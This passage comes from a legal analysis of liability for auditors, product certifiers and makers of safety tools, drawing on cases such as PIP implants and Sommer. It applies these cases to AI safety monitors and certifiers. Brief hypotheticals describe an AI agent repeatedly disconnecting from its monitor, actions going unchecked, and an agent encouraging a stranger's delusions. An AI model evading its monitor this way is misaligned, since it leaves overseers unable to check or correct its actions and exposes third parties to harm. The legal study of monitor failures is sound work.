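Touche defended its audit by saying that it had tested a sample of about 200 invoices, but it did not say that the sample included any of the 17 behind the fictitious sales. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo accepted that sampling was probably enough for ordinary entries. It was not enough for an entry that someone had added by hand and that appeared in no other book.

A modern program can compare every ledger entry with the company's other records, and that comparison would have flagged this one immediately. But a program that checked only whether each sale had an invoice would have missed it, because Stern's staff had produced invoices for all the fictitious sales. A person who looked at the invoices might have noticed that they had no shipping or customer order numbers.

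Checking every entry can also produce more flags than auditors have time to examine, so they have to rely on a sample again. Suppose a ledger has 1,000,000 entries, 20 of them fraudulent. An audit tool flags 18 of the 20, but it also flags 0.5% of the honest entries, or about 5,000, so only about one flag in 280 is a real fraud. If the auditors have time to examine 60 flags chosen at random, they have about a 20% chance of finding even one fraudulent entry.

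The auditors' legal position may be worse than if they had never used the tool. In a lawsuit, the 18 correct flags would count against them, as a correct flag on a brain scan does against a radiologist who dismissed it. They could answer that nobody can investigate 5,000 entries by hand, but they would need a good reason for choosing the 60 they did. Examining the largest entries first, or those added after the books closed, would be easier to defend than picking at random.

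The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, adopted rules on "technology-assisted analysis" in June 2024. They apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors use software to select items to investigate, they must consider whether an item reveals an error in the accounts, a weakness in the company's controls or a risk they had overlooked. If they use one analysis for two purposes, it must be good enough for both.

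The PCAOB also requires the auditor to evaluate whether electronic records that the client received from somebody else, such as a customer's order, are reliable, since the client could have changed them before handing them over. A program that compared Stern's ledger with forged customer orders would have found that they matched and missed the fraud.

These rules do not set a minimum accuracy for audit software. They could still matter in court because, according to Shore, some judges treat professional auditing standards as the definition of reasonable care, not just as evidence of it.

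In June 2025, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on AI in audits. It uses a hypothetical AI tool to show how a firm might introduce one, and explains what auditors should document. The same day, the FRC published a review of how the six largest British audit firms approve automated tools for staff use. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

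This is a serious gap, because approving a tool before release doesn't show whether auditors find more errors with it. They might find fewer if they stop checking entries the tool hasn't flagged.

A firm could measure part of this quite cheaply by adding 100 fictitious sales to copies of old ledgers, giving them to audit teams with and without the tool, and counting how many each team finds. If the teams found 60 with the tool and 70 without it, the firm would have good reason to stop using the tool or change how its staff work with it. With or without the tool, the firm would be liable to its client for a careless audit, just as Touche had to answer for the work of its junior staff.

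## Product safety: when inspectors and certifiers owe a duty to victims

People injured by a product that somebody had inspected or certified have a better chance of winning than the lenders and investors who sued auditors, because they suffered physical harm rather than financial loss. But they are suing a company that neither made nor sold the product, and they have usually never dealt with that company.

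A certifier is not normally subject to the strict liability that *Greenman* imposed on manufacturers, because it only gives an opinion of the product, usually to the manufacturer that paid for it. An injured person therefore generally has to prove that the certifier was negligent.

### A magazine's seal of approval

On 30 March 1966, a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes. She slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly injured. The shoes carried the "Consumers' Guaranty Seal" of *Good Housekeeping*, whose publisher, Hearst, told readers it had satisfied itself that the products advertised in the magazine were good. Hanberry said that she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all.

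In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the trial judge dismissed a buyer's claims against Hearst before hearing any evidence, but the California Court of Appeal revived those for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst took money for the use of its seal, and the seal was meant to persuade people to buy, so the court held that Hearst owed a duty of ordinary care to buyers who relied on the seal.

Hearst pointed out that the seal promised only a replacement or refund, but the court held that this did not limit a claim for personal injury. Hearst also could not dismiss "good ones" as mere opinion, because it had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge of the product. Its best argument was that everyone knows new soles are slippery, and the court left that question for trial.

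The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. Hearst had claimed, at most, to have examined samples, which can show that a design is good but not that every pair of shoes left the factory without a fault. Strict liability would have made Hearst pay for individual faulty pairs that its tests could not have caught. Some scholars have proposed capped strict liability for financial gatekeepers, but Langenbucher argues that this would not suit companies that check AI.

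The claim that survived rested on section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers false information that leads to physical harm. Unlike section 552, the rule for auditors, it can protect people who never saw the information. For example, a delivery company might buy a robot because a careless certifier reported that its brakes worked, and the robot might then hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian may have a claim because the company relied on the report, as long as the certifier should have expected that reliance to put pedestrians at risk.

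*Hanberry* has had limited influence. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported decision in the state to hold a publisher liable for an advertised product, and rejected a claim against a magazine that had only carried an advertisement for tampons. Section 311 also requires a physical injury. The law firm Severson describes a claim that a certifier had wrongly approved chicken as humanely raised, where section 311 did not apply because the plaintiff had suffered no injury.

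### Careless inspections and section 324A

A victim who can't show that anyone acted on false information may still be able to sue over the inspection itself. Section 324A of the same *Restatement* applies to anyone who undertakes a service for somebody else, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they do it carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they are liable when at least one of three further conditions holds. The table applies each condition to a fairground that hires an engineer to inspect a ride. The engineer passes the ride, but a seat later comes loose and injures a rider.

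| Condition | Facts that would satisfy it | Facts that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's carelessness increased the risk | The engineer removed a sound bolt to examine it and put it back loosely | The engineer overlooked a bolt that was already cracked |
| The engineer had taken over a duty that the fairground owed to riders | The fairground left all its safety checks to the engineer | The inspection was an extra, on top of the fairground's own checks |
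| The harm happened because the fairground or the rider relied on the inspection | The fairground cancelled its own check of the bolts because the ride had passed | The fairground would have run the ride without checking it anyway |

Courts disagree about when a careless inspection increases the risk. Suppose a seat on an amusement ride has a 1 in 100 chance of coming loose over the summer if nobody inspects the ride, and a 1 in 1,000 chance after a careful inspection. If an engineer inspects the ride but misses a cracked bolt, the chance stays at 1 in 100. That is ten times the risk after a careful inspection, but the same as the risk with no inspection.

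In *Myers v. United States* (1994), families of miners killed in an explosion argued that government inspectors had carelessly missed the danger. A federal appeals court compared the inspections with no inspection and held that the inspectors had not increased the risk. This seems the better reading, because if the comparison were with a careful inspection, almost every harmful mistake would count as an increase in risk, and the other two conditions would hardly matter.

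Reliance on the inspection is often easier to prove than it sounds, because the fairground's own reliance is enough, even if the rider never saw a certificate. But the section mentions only reliance by the client or the injured person. If a town official licensed the ride because it had passed, the official's reliance would not count on a literal reading.

### An exploding fire extinguisher

In January 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when a co-worker's fire extinguisher exploded and injured him. Underwriters' Laboratories, a non-profit testing organisation, had tested the product for its manufacturer and put it on a public list. The extinguisher had a label with the organisation's name and the word "Inspected".

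In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), Hempstead alleged that Underwriters' Laboratories had carelessly approved a dangerous design. The organisation asked a federal court in Delaware for summary judgment, arguing that it did not approve designs and had no legal relationship with him. The judge called the first argument "straining at words", because the organisation listed only products that met its standards of construction and performance. He found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability, so he turned to section 324A. He held that a careless approval had "obviously increased the risk" to Hempstead.

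He was comparing the approval with a careful one, the comparison that the court later rejected in *Myers*. A better argument for the same result was that the county's fire code required extinguishers in apartment buildings and let the official who chose them rely on the organisation's list. Without the listing, this extinguisher might never have been in the building. An approval that puts a dangerous product into use can therefore increase the risk even compared with no approval.

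*Hempstead* left much undecided. The judge assumed for the purposes of the motion that the approval was careless, and he was predicting what Virginia's courts would decide. Underwriters' Laboratories blamed the manufacturer's poor metalwork rather than the design, and it could still have won at trial with that defense.

The judge also did not decide whether the label was misleading. Manufacturers tested their own products and attached the labels, and staff from Underwriters' Laboratories visited the factories to check the manufacturers' work. "Inspected" on the label therefore did not mean that anyone from the organisation had looked at the extinguisher that exploded.

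### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval from a *notified body* to sell its breast implants in the European Union. Notified bodies are organisations that EU countries designate to assess products before sale, and the EU's AI Act gives them a role for some high-risk AI systems. PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in March 2004. TÜV's French affiliate took part in the audits.

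From late 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of Nusil's approved gel. The industrial gel was seven times cheaper, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017). French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so health authorities advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

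PIP went into liquidation the same month, and its managers were later convicted of fraud. Its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The women therefore needed a defendant that could pay, and many sued TÜV.

One of them, a German woman named Schmitt, sought €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

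The EU court added that the certification rules are meant to protect patients, and that national law governs when a careless notified body must compensate them. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported that TÜV was "not responsible", but the court had not decided that.

#### Germany: a possible claim, but no successful ones

The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. The lower courts had found no warning signs that would have obliged TÜV to do more.

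In February 2020, the same court considered a claim by a health insurer that had paid for women's further operations. It held that the insurer could not sue on TÜV's contract with PIP, because that contract did not protect the patients. But the insurer could have a claim in tort, because the medical device rules were meant to protect patients. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether TÜV had broken those rules.

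This made little practical difference. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that more than 240 German decisions dismissed claims against the company, the last of which had become final by November 2023, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

#### France: the missing gel

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) reported that a commercial court in Toulon first held TÜV liable to women and distributors who had sought more than €50 million. Reuters' *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case* (2015) reported that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment, finding that TÜV had met its obligations as a certifier.

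In October 2018, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set the appeal ruling aside. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court reasoned that TÜV should have investigated further because TÜV's side had said that it checked PIP's raw material records.

Those records showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. PIP's staff had deleted purchases of the industrial gel from the computer system but had not invented purchases of Nusil gel to replace them.

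In one of four rulings on 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld the finding that this was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. TÜV could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV objected that comparing purchases with production was complicated. An auditor would have had to find one gel among many raw materials, calculate how much the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that the comparison made sense only if there was already some sign of a problem. That argument is weak when a company has bought none of its main ingredient for a year, though it would be a good one if the shortfall were 10%. Old stock might have explained the gap, but one question to the supplier would have shown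 whether it did.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland describes itself as a victim of PIP's fraud and says its job was to verify procedures, not to test implants. The criminal courts found that PIP had defrauded the company. But a certifier can be both deceived and careless, and PIP's purchasing was one of the procedures that the auditors checked.

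A companion ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023) also upheld the liability of TÜV's French affiliate. The affiliate's auditors had found repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The affiliate had also grown close to PIP, and even set the fee PIP paid for certification. In France, people outside a contract can sue in tort if a breach of it harmed them, so the women could rely on duties the affiliate had accepted in its contract with TÜV.

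The women did not have to prove that they had read a certificate. The court accepted that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, gives users confidence even outside the EU. It also accepted that sales would have stopped sooner if TÜV and its affiliate had done their jobs. The women could recover damages for anxiety without individual medical evidence, because health authorities had advised them all to have regular checks or, in some countries, to have the implants removed.

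The courts disagreed about when TÜV's liability began. The Aix court had made TÜV pay for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the Cour de cassation quashed that part of the judgment. A Paris court had started TÜV's liability in September 2006, but the Cour de cassation quashed that date for one distributor because the purchase records had been suspicious well before then. It sent both issues to the appeal court in Lyon.

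Both sides could therefore claim success. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that TÜV's liability was definitively confirmed, while TÜV emphasised that the court had quashed all or part of every judgment before it. The finding of fault in the Aix case is final, but the Cour de cassation left the damages to be decided again.

The compensation is large in total but modest for each woman. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that in February 2021 the court allowed claims by 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) put the payment at €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. In a later group of 13 women, awards ranged from €7,000 to more than €37,000, according to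 Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

Later French rulings have kept to this approach. The Cour de cassation held in two 2024 decisions that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites both decisions.

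French and German courts applied the same European rules to the same certifier, so the different outcomes seem to come mainly from the evidence. The French courts had the results of a criminal investigation, including statements by TÜV's auditors that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in an audit. In Schmitt's case, the German courts found no warning signs.

### The audit at Jensen Farms

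In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that infected 147 people and killed 33. On 25 July, less than a week before the first known illness, an auditor had scored the farm's packing house 96% and rated it "superior". The auditor worked for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs, the food safety company the farm had hired.

US Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited in September and found listeria in 13 of 39 samples from the packing house. Water pooled on the floor, and some of the equipment was hard to clean and had been used for potatoes. The farm was also washing its melons without antimicrobial treatment. The auditor had noted this on the first page of the report but still gave the high score.

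Victims sued the farm, its distributor, several retailers and PrimusLabs. The farm went bankrupt in 2012. Its owners, who pleaded guilty to federal food safety offences, also sued PrimusLabs over the audit. PrimusLabs argued that it owed consumers no duty. Many of the victims' cases settled confidentially in 2015, and no appeals court ruled on that argument.

The victims alleged that the distributor would not have sold the melons if the farm had failed its audit. Without that allegation, they would have had trouble under section 324A, because an auditor who merely fails to detect bacteria already on the melons does not make them more dangerous. The farm's recall covered melons shipped from 29 July to 10 September, after the audit, so a failing score might have kept them off the market.

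That argument resembles Hempstead's best one, that his employer might not have had the extinguisher if it had not been listed. The argument would have been even stronger if the owners could show they had relied on the score themselves, for example by dropping a plan to treat the wash water. PrimusLabs could have replied that its report disclosed the untreated water, so the farm and any buyer who read the first page knew about it.

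### What the inspector agreed to check, and what it saw

A narrow inspection protects a certifier best when its public claims are equally narrow. Hearst avoided strict liability because it had never claimed to examine every pair of shoes, but it still had to take reasonable care in making the claims it did make. PrimusLabs was not hired to test melons for listeria, but a "superior" rating for a packing house suggests more than a completed checklist, especially to a buyer who sees only the score.

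Access to records can increase a certifier's responsibility. Under *Schmitt*, TÜV had no general duty to read PIP's business records, but the French courts held it responsible for a gap in the records its auditors did check. This could encourage certifiers to look at as little as possible, much as section 552 discourages auditors from asking what a report is for. The French courts reduced that danger by treating checks on raw materials as a normal part of an audit, so a certifier that skipped them would also be careless.

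Some warning signs are visible only when two records are compared. PIP's production figures looked normal until someone compared them with its gel purchases. An AI certifier might find a similar gap if a client's logs showed that an agent had completed 80,000 tasks in a month but its safety monitor had checked none of them. A certifier that had both logs would struggle to explain why it renewed the certificate without asking about the gap.

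Reliance matters most when it determines whether the product reaches the victim. Hanberry read the seal and bought the shoes, but the women with PIP implants did not need to have read anything, because the implants could not have been sold in the EU without the certificate. But if a firm obtains a voluntary AI certificate after launching its agent, and no customer or insurer asks to see it, a victim will struggle to show that refusing the certificate would have prevented the accident. The victim would need evidence that the firm itself relied on the certificate, such as an email cancelling its own tests because the agent had passed.

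## Makers of safety tools: defects, disclaimers and alarm contracts

Unlike a certifier, who gives an opinion of somebody else's product, a tool maker sells the product that failed. If a court treats an AI safety monitor as a defective product, the victim may not have to prove that its maker was careless. But every monitor misses some harmful actions, so a single miss can't prove a defect.

### When a miss is a defect

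In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as the defective wheel in MacPherson v. Buick. This kind of defect rarely matters for software, because every customer gets the same code. Someone harmed after a monitor failed would more likely base a claim on its design, its warnings or its maker's description of it.

**Design defect.** A design is usually defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Under California's standard jury instruction, quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the victim must first prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what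 it would have cost. In most other states, the victim has to prove that a better design existed.

Suppose the monitor in the running example catches 90 of the 100 harmful actions, and its maker could have used a design that catches 95. The better design would prevent another $250,000 of harm a year, but it would also block 10,000 more harmless tasks. If each false alarm costs $10 in staff time, the extra false alarms cost $100,000, which is less than the harm prevented, so the maker should have used the better design. At $40 each, they cost $400,000, and the existing design is acceptable even though it misses five more harmful actions.

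Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is awkward to apply to monitors. The firm using the monitor expects one miss in ten because the vendor told it so, and the stranger whom the agent injures has no expectations about a product they have never heard of.

**Failure to warn.** A product can also be defective because its maker did not give reasonable warnings about foreseeable dangers. Publishing an accurate average detection rate may not be enough. Suppose 80 of the 100 harmful actions are in English and 20 are in Spanish, and the monitor catches 78 of the first group and 12 of the second. The advertised 90% is correct, but the monitor misses 40% of the harmful actions in Spanish. A vendor that knows this and publishes only the average has left out the fact its customer most needs. Even with a warning, a maker is generally not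 excused if it could easily have made the product safer.

**Misdescription.** A vendor that advertises a tool as 90% effective when it is 70% effective has made a false claim, even if the design is good. Under section 402B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller that publicly misstates an important fact about a product is strictly liable for physical harm to a consumer when someone justifiably relied on the claim. The section leaves open whether non-consumers can also recover, and most victims of an AI agent would be non-consumers.

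| The vendor advertises 90%, and... | Design defect? | Failure to warn? | Misdescription? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the figure is right and no better design was practical | No | No | No |
| the figure is right, but a cheap change would have raised it to 95% | Yes | No | No |
| the figure is right on average, but the vendor hid a 60% rate in Spanish | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| the true figure is 70% | Depends on the alternatives | Probably, if the vendor knew | Yes |

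By the reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a monitor's maker should be liable for the accidents that a properly designed monitor would have stopped, but not for the rest. It should be liable for those accidents even if the agent would have caused them with no monitor at all. In *Larsen*, a head-on collision drove a Corvair's steering column into the driver's head. The design had not caused the collision, but a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could be liable for the extra injuries that a safer design would have avoided.

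### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product law defines a product mainly as "tangible personal property". Van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had usually held that software on its own is not a product. Some recent decisions have held that it is.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with AI characters on the company's app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

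Courts don't normally treat words and ideas as products, so a reader can't bring a product claim against a publisher because a book inspired a crime. The federal judge, Anne Conway, therefore separated the app's content from its design. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, including its failure to confirm users' ages and the human mannerisms the company had given its characters. She followed an earlier Florida ruling on Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit somebody. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

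A safety monitor should pass this test more easily than a chatbot. Its output is little more than "allow" or "block", and the victim is complaining about how the monitor works rather than any idea it expressed.

*Garcia* is still weak authority, because Conway assumed the mother's allegations were true when deciding whether the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any trial. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may prove "false hope" for plaintiffs. Chambers sees the ruling as part of a trend of courts extending their analysis of social media design to AI systems. According to Ramakrishnan, a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product, but a California state judge had decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not. The California judge nevertheless let the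 negligence claims proceed, so a careful plaintiff will bring both product liability and negligence claims.

Even if software counts as a product, product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses. If an AI agent pays a fake invoice with a stranger's money, the stranger will usually need some other claim.

### Harm that product liability does not cover

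Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies only when somebody has sold a product or distributed it commercially. It would not cover a developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly and lets an insider steal it, or one that gives a copy to an outside tester with poor security. It almost certainly would not cover a developer that releases a model freely with no commercial motive.

It also would not cover a company that keeps its AI for its own use. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's in-house sales agent encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother until the stranger attacks the brother. The developer never sold the agent, so the injured brother would have to sue for negligence.

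If a firm writes a monitor for its own agent, it has not sold the monitor to anyone, so an accident victim has no product liability claim over the monitor's faults. If the firm buys the same monitor from a vendor, the victim may have a strict liability claim against the vendor rather than the firm.

Ramakrishnan also argues that product law can direct jurors' attention to the wrong thing. Developers largely discover a model's behaviour through training instead of designing it, so their actual mistake may be testing it too little. Asking a jury about "an alternative design" raises that issue only indirectly. If a vendor promises that its staff will read the monitor's alerts and nobody does, the software has no design defect.

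For these reasons Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis of liability, with two changes. Courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They should also let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model does something closely resembling a deliberate wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. A monitor that silently stopped checking anything would probably meet that test, but one that misses one action in ten, as advertised, probably would not.

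### Monitors built into another firm's system

A monitor may also be one part of a larger product, such as a delivery robot. Under the *component-part rule*, the supplier of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in fitting the part into the finished product and the combination was defective.

Setzer's mother relied on this rule against Google. Conway held that using technology similar to Google's published research would not make Google a supplier of a component. But the mother had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and provided computing services without which the app could not have existed. Conway held that these allegations, if true, were enough. Conway contrasted an earlier case in which a company had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn.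 The court in that case held that the collaboration was not substantial participation, since most parts are designed to work inside something else.

A vendor that sells everyone the same monitor through a standard interface is liable only if the monitor is defective. A vendor takes on more risk if its engineers choose which of a robot's actions to send to the monitor. If they leave out braking commands, the robot may be defective because of how they connected the monitor, even if the monitor itself works perfectly.

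### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. The only software it excludes is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

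A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including, for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". The directive's introductory text gives a smoke alarm as an example of such a product, and the description also fits safety monitors.

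This does not make every miss a defect, because the failure is one factor among several. The court also considers how the maker presented the product, so honestly stating the 10% miss rate should help the maker. But expectations depend on the public at large rather than on one customer's contract, and a vendor could not make a poor monitor acceptable just by admitting in the manual that the monitor was poor.

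Victims still have to prove the defect, their damage and the link between the two, but the directive gives them several kinds of help:

- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has shown a plausible claim. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
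- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But it usually can't argue that the product was safe when sold if it controlled the software updates and the defect came from a later update or the lack of a necessary one.

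A component maker is liable alongside the manufacturer if its defective part made the whole product defective. The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that develops a product for its own use, which covers much of the gap for in-house products that Ramakrishnan describes in American law.

The directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes a maker's liability to the injured person. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, such as family photos that an agent deletes. A person who only loses money could not claim.

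EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so if a country is late, someone injured there would have to sue under its existing law, which its courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Countries may also disallow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable for certain kinds of product, so a vendor's liability will vary somewhat across the EU.

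### Alarm companies and their $250 caps

Alarm-monitoring companies are the closest older equivalent to monitor vendors. They receive signals from many customers for a small fee each, and a missed signal can cost someone millions. Their contracts usually limit liability to a trivial sum.

On a Saturday in November 1981, a sprinkler in a building in Queens, New York, began discharging about 2,760 gallons of water an hour. Nobody was there, and the alarm failed. By Monday the water had done more than $1 million of damage to the stock of Eaves Brooks, a tenant that rented out theatre costumes. The sprinkler heads dated from 1915, and national standards recommended replacing any made before 1920.

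In *Eaves Brooks Costume Co. v. Y.B.H. Realty Corp.* (Wachtler, 1990), New York's highest court held that a landlord's sprinkler inspection company and alarm company owed no duty of care to a tenant. The landlord had paid the sprinkler company $120 a year for twelve inspections, with liability capped at $100, and the alarm company $660 a year, with liability capped at $250. The caps did not bind the tenant, but they were evidence of how little the companies had agreed to take on.

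Wachtler's main reason was that the tenant and landlord knew what the costumes were worth and could insure them, whereas the alarm companies neither knew nor could control their value. If the companies had to cover such losses, they would raise everybody's fees, and customers with little to lose would subsidise those with a lot. For example, if one customer in 10,000 lost $1 million each year, the inspection company would need another $100 from every customer, nearly doubling its fee.

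The reasoning is less convincing when an AI agent injures a stranger, who has no lease to negotiate and may have no insurance for the loss. A monitor vendor also knows more about the risk than an alarm company, because the agent's proposed actions pass through the vendor's software. The vendor can see whether a customer is sending $50 refunds or controlling a crane, and charge accordingly.

#### The dispatcher who ignored the fire

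In *Sommer v. Federal Signal*, the owner of a 42-storey Manhattan building paid Holmes Protection to pass fire alarms on to the fire department. On a Saturday in April 1985, the owner asked Holmes to suspend the service during building work. Holmes restored it that night, as it normally did.

On Monday morning the building's chief engineer, not knowing that the service was already on, called to have it turned back on. The request confused the dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, who concluded without checking that the engineer wanted it off. Within ten minutes Holmes began receiving fire signals from the building, but the dispatcher ignored them. Other people reported the fire some minutes later. The owner claimed more than $7 million.

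Holmes's contract excluded liability for negligence and, as an alternative, capped it at $250 or 10% of the annual fee, whichever was less. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp*, Kaye (1992), writing for New York's highest court, held that such clauses do not protect a company from liability for gross negligence. Konon (1994), in a law review note also titled *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp*, explains that gross negligence here means conduct showing reckless indifference to other people's rights, which "smacks of intentional wrongdoing". The court left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had made a simple mistake or acted recklessly. If it was a simple mistake, the clauses would stand and the owner would recover almost nothing.

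The court also held that Holmes owed the owner a duty of care apart from the contract, because a careless fire alarm service can have catastrophic consequences. That duty did not extend to the building's tenants. The other companies that the owner sued could still seek a share of the damages from Holmes for ordinary negligence, because they had not agreed to the contract's terms.

#### What counts as gross negligence

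A later burglary case shows how a vendor might lose the protection of its cap. Over a weekend in March 2004, burglars used blowtorches to break into the vault of Abacus, a bank in Lower Manhattan, and allegedly took about $1.5 million in cash and customers' property. Neither of the bank's two alarm companies, ADT and Diebold, called the police. The bank's expert said there had been 17 phone line failures in the previous three months. The bank said both companies had known for weeks or months that their equipment was malfunctioning, but had neither investigated nor told anyone at the branch.

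In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (Ciparick, 2012), the court held that an alarm company was grossly negligent if, as alleged, it knew that its system had failed and said nothing. Gross negligence could defeat the cap on the company's liability. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a furrier claimed that an alarm company had installed too few sensors and never come back to inspect them. That was only ordinary negligence, so the cap still applied.

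The same distinction would suit AI monitors. A vendor could probably still rely on its liability cap against its customer if its monitor missed 10% or even 30% of harmful actions, but it might lose that protection if its own logs recorded the customer's agent repeatedly disconnecting from the monitor and it told nobody.

Diebold won despite the allegations of gross negligence because its contract required the bank to insure against theft and to recover any loss only from its insurer. ADT's contract had no such clause, so the bank could sue ADT for breach of contract. New York's courts treat such a clause as an agreement about who buys insurance rather than an exemption from liability, although the effect on the customer's claim is much the same. Like a cap on liability, the clause could not bind an injured person who was not a party to the contract.

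The bank had no separate tort claim against ADT, unlike the building's owner in *Sommer*. The difference seems to be that a failed fire alarm endangers the public, while a failed burglar alarm mostly endangers the customer's property. A vendor whose monitor supervises a drug pump should therefore expect to owe duties beyond its contract, while a vendor whose monitor checks invoices is more likely to be held only to the contract.

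### Claims about detection tools

A vendor can define its job narrowly in a contract while promising much more in its advertising. In HeartWise's case, the licence defeated a negligence claim, but the brochure helped a fraud claim survive. Two recent disputes concern companies that sold automated weapons detection to schools.

Evolv advertised its walk-through scanners as using AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of misleading customers, saying the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, they reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. EFF, a digital rights group, notes another allegation, that the scanners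 could detect only metal, although Evolv had insisted they were not metal detectors.

Evolv had also cited a test by what it called a "fully independent third party". According to a statement by FTC Commissioner Ferguson, the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report. A school that relied on this test could not easily have discovered the problem.

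Evolv settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), prohibits Evolv from making claims about accuracy, false alarms, test results or its use of AI unless it has reliable evidence for them. The order also let certain schools that had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had seen how the scanners performed before committing. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the complaint but not the right to cancel.

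The FTC could act without proving that a false claim had caused any particular injury, so its powers are useful against a monitor vendor that exaggerates its catch rate. But the order imposed no fine and did not compensate anyone, including the student who was stabbed.

#### The shooting at Antioch High School

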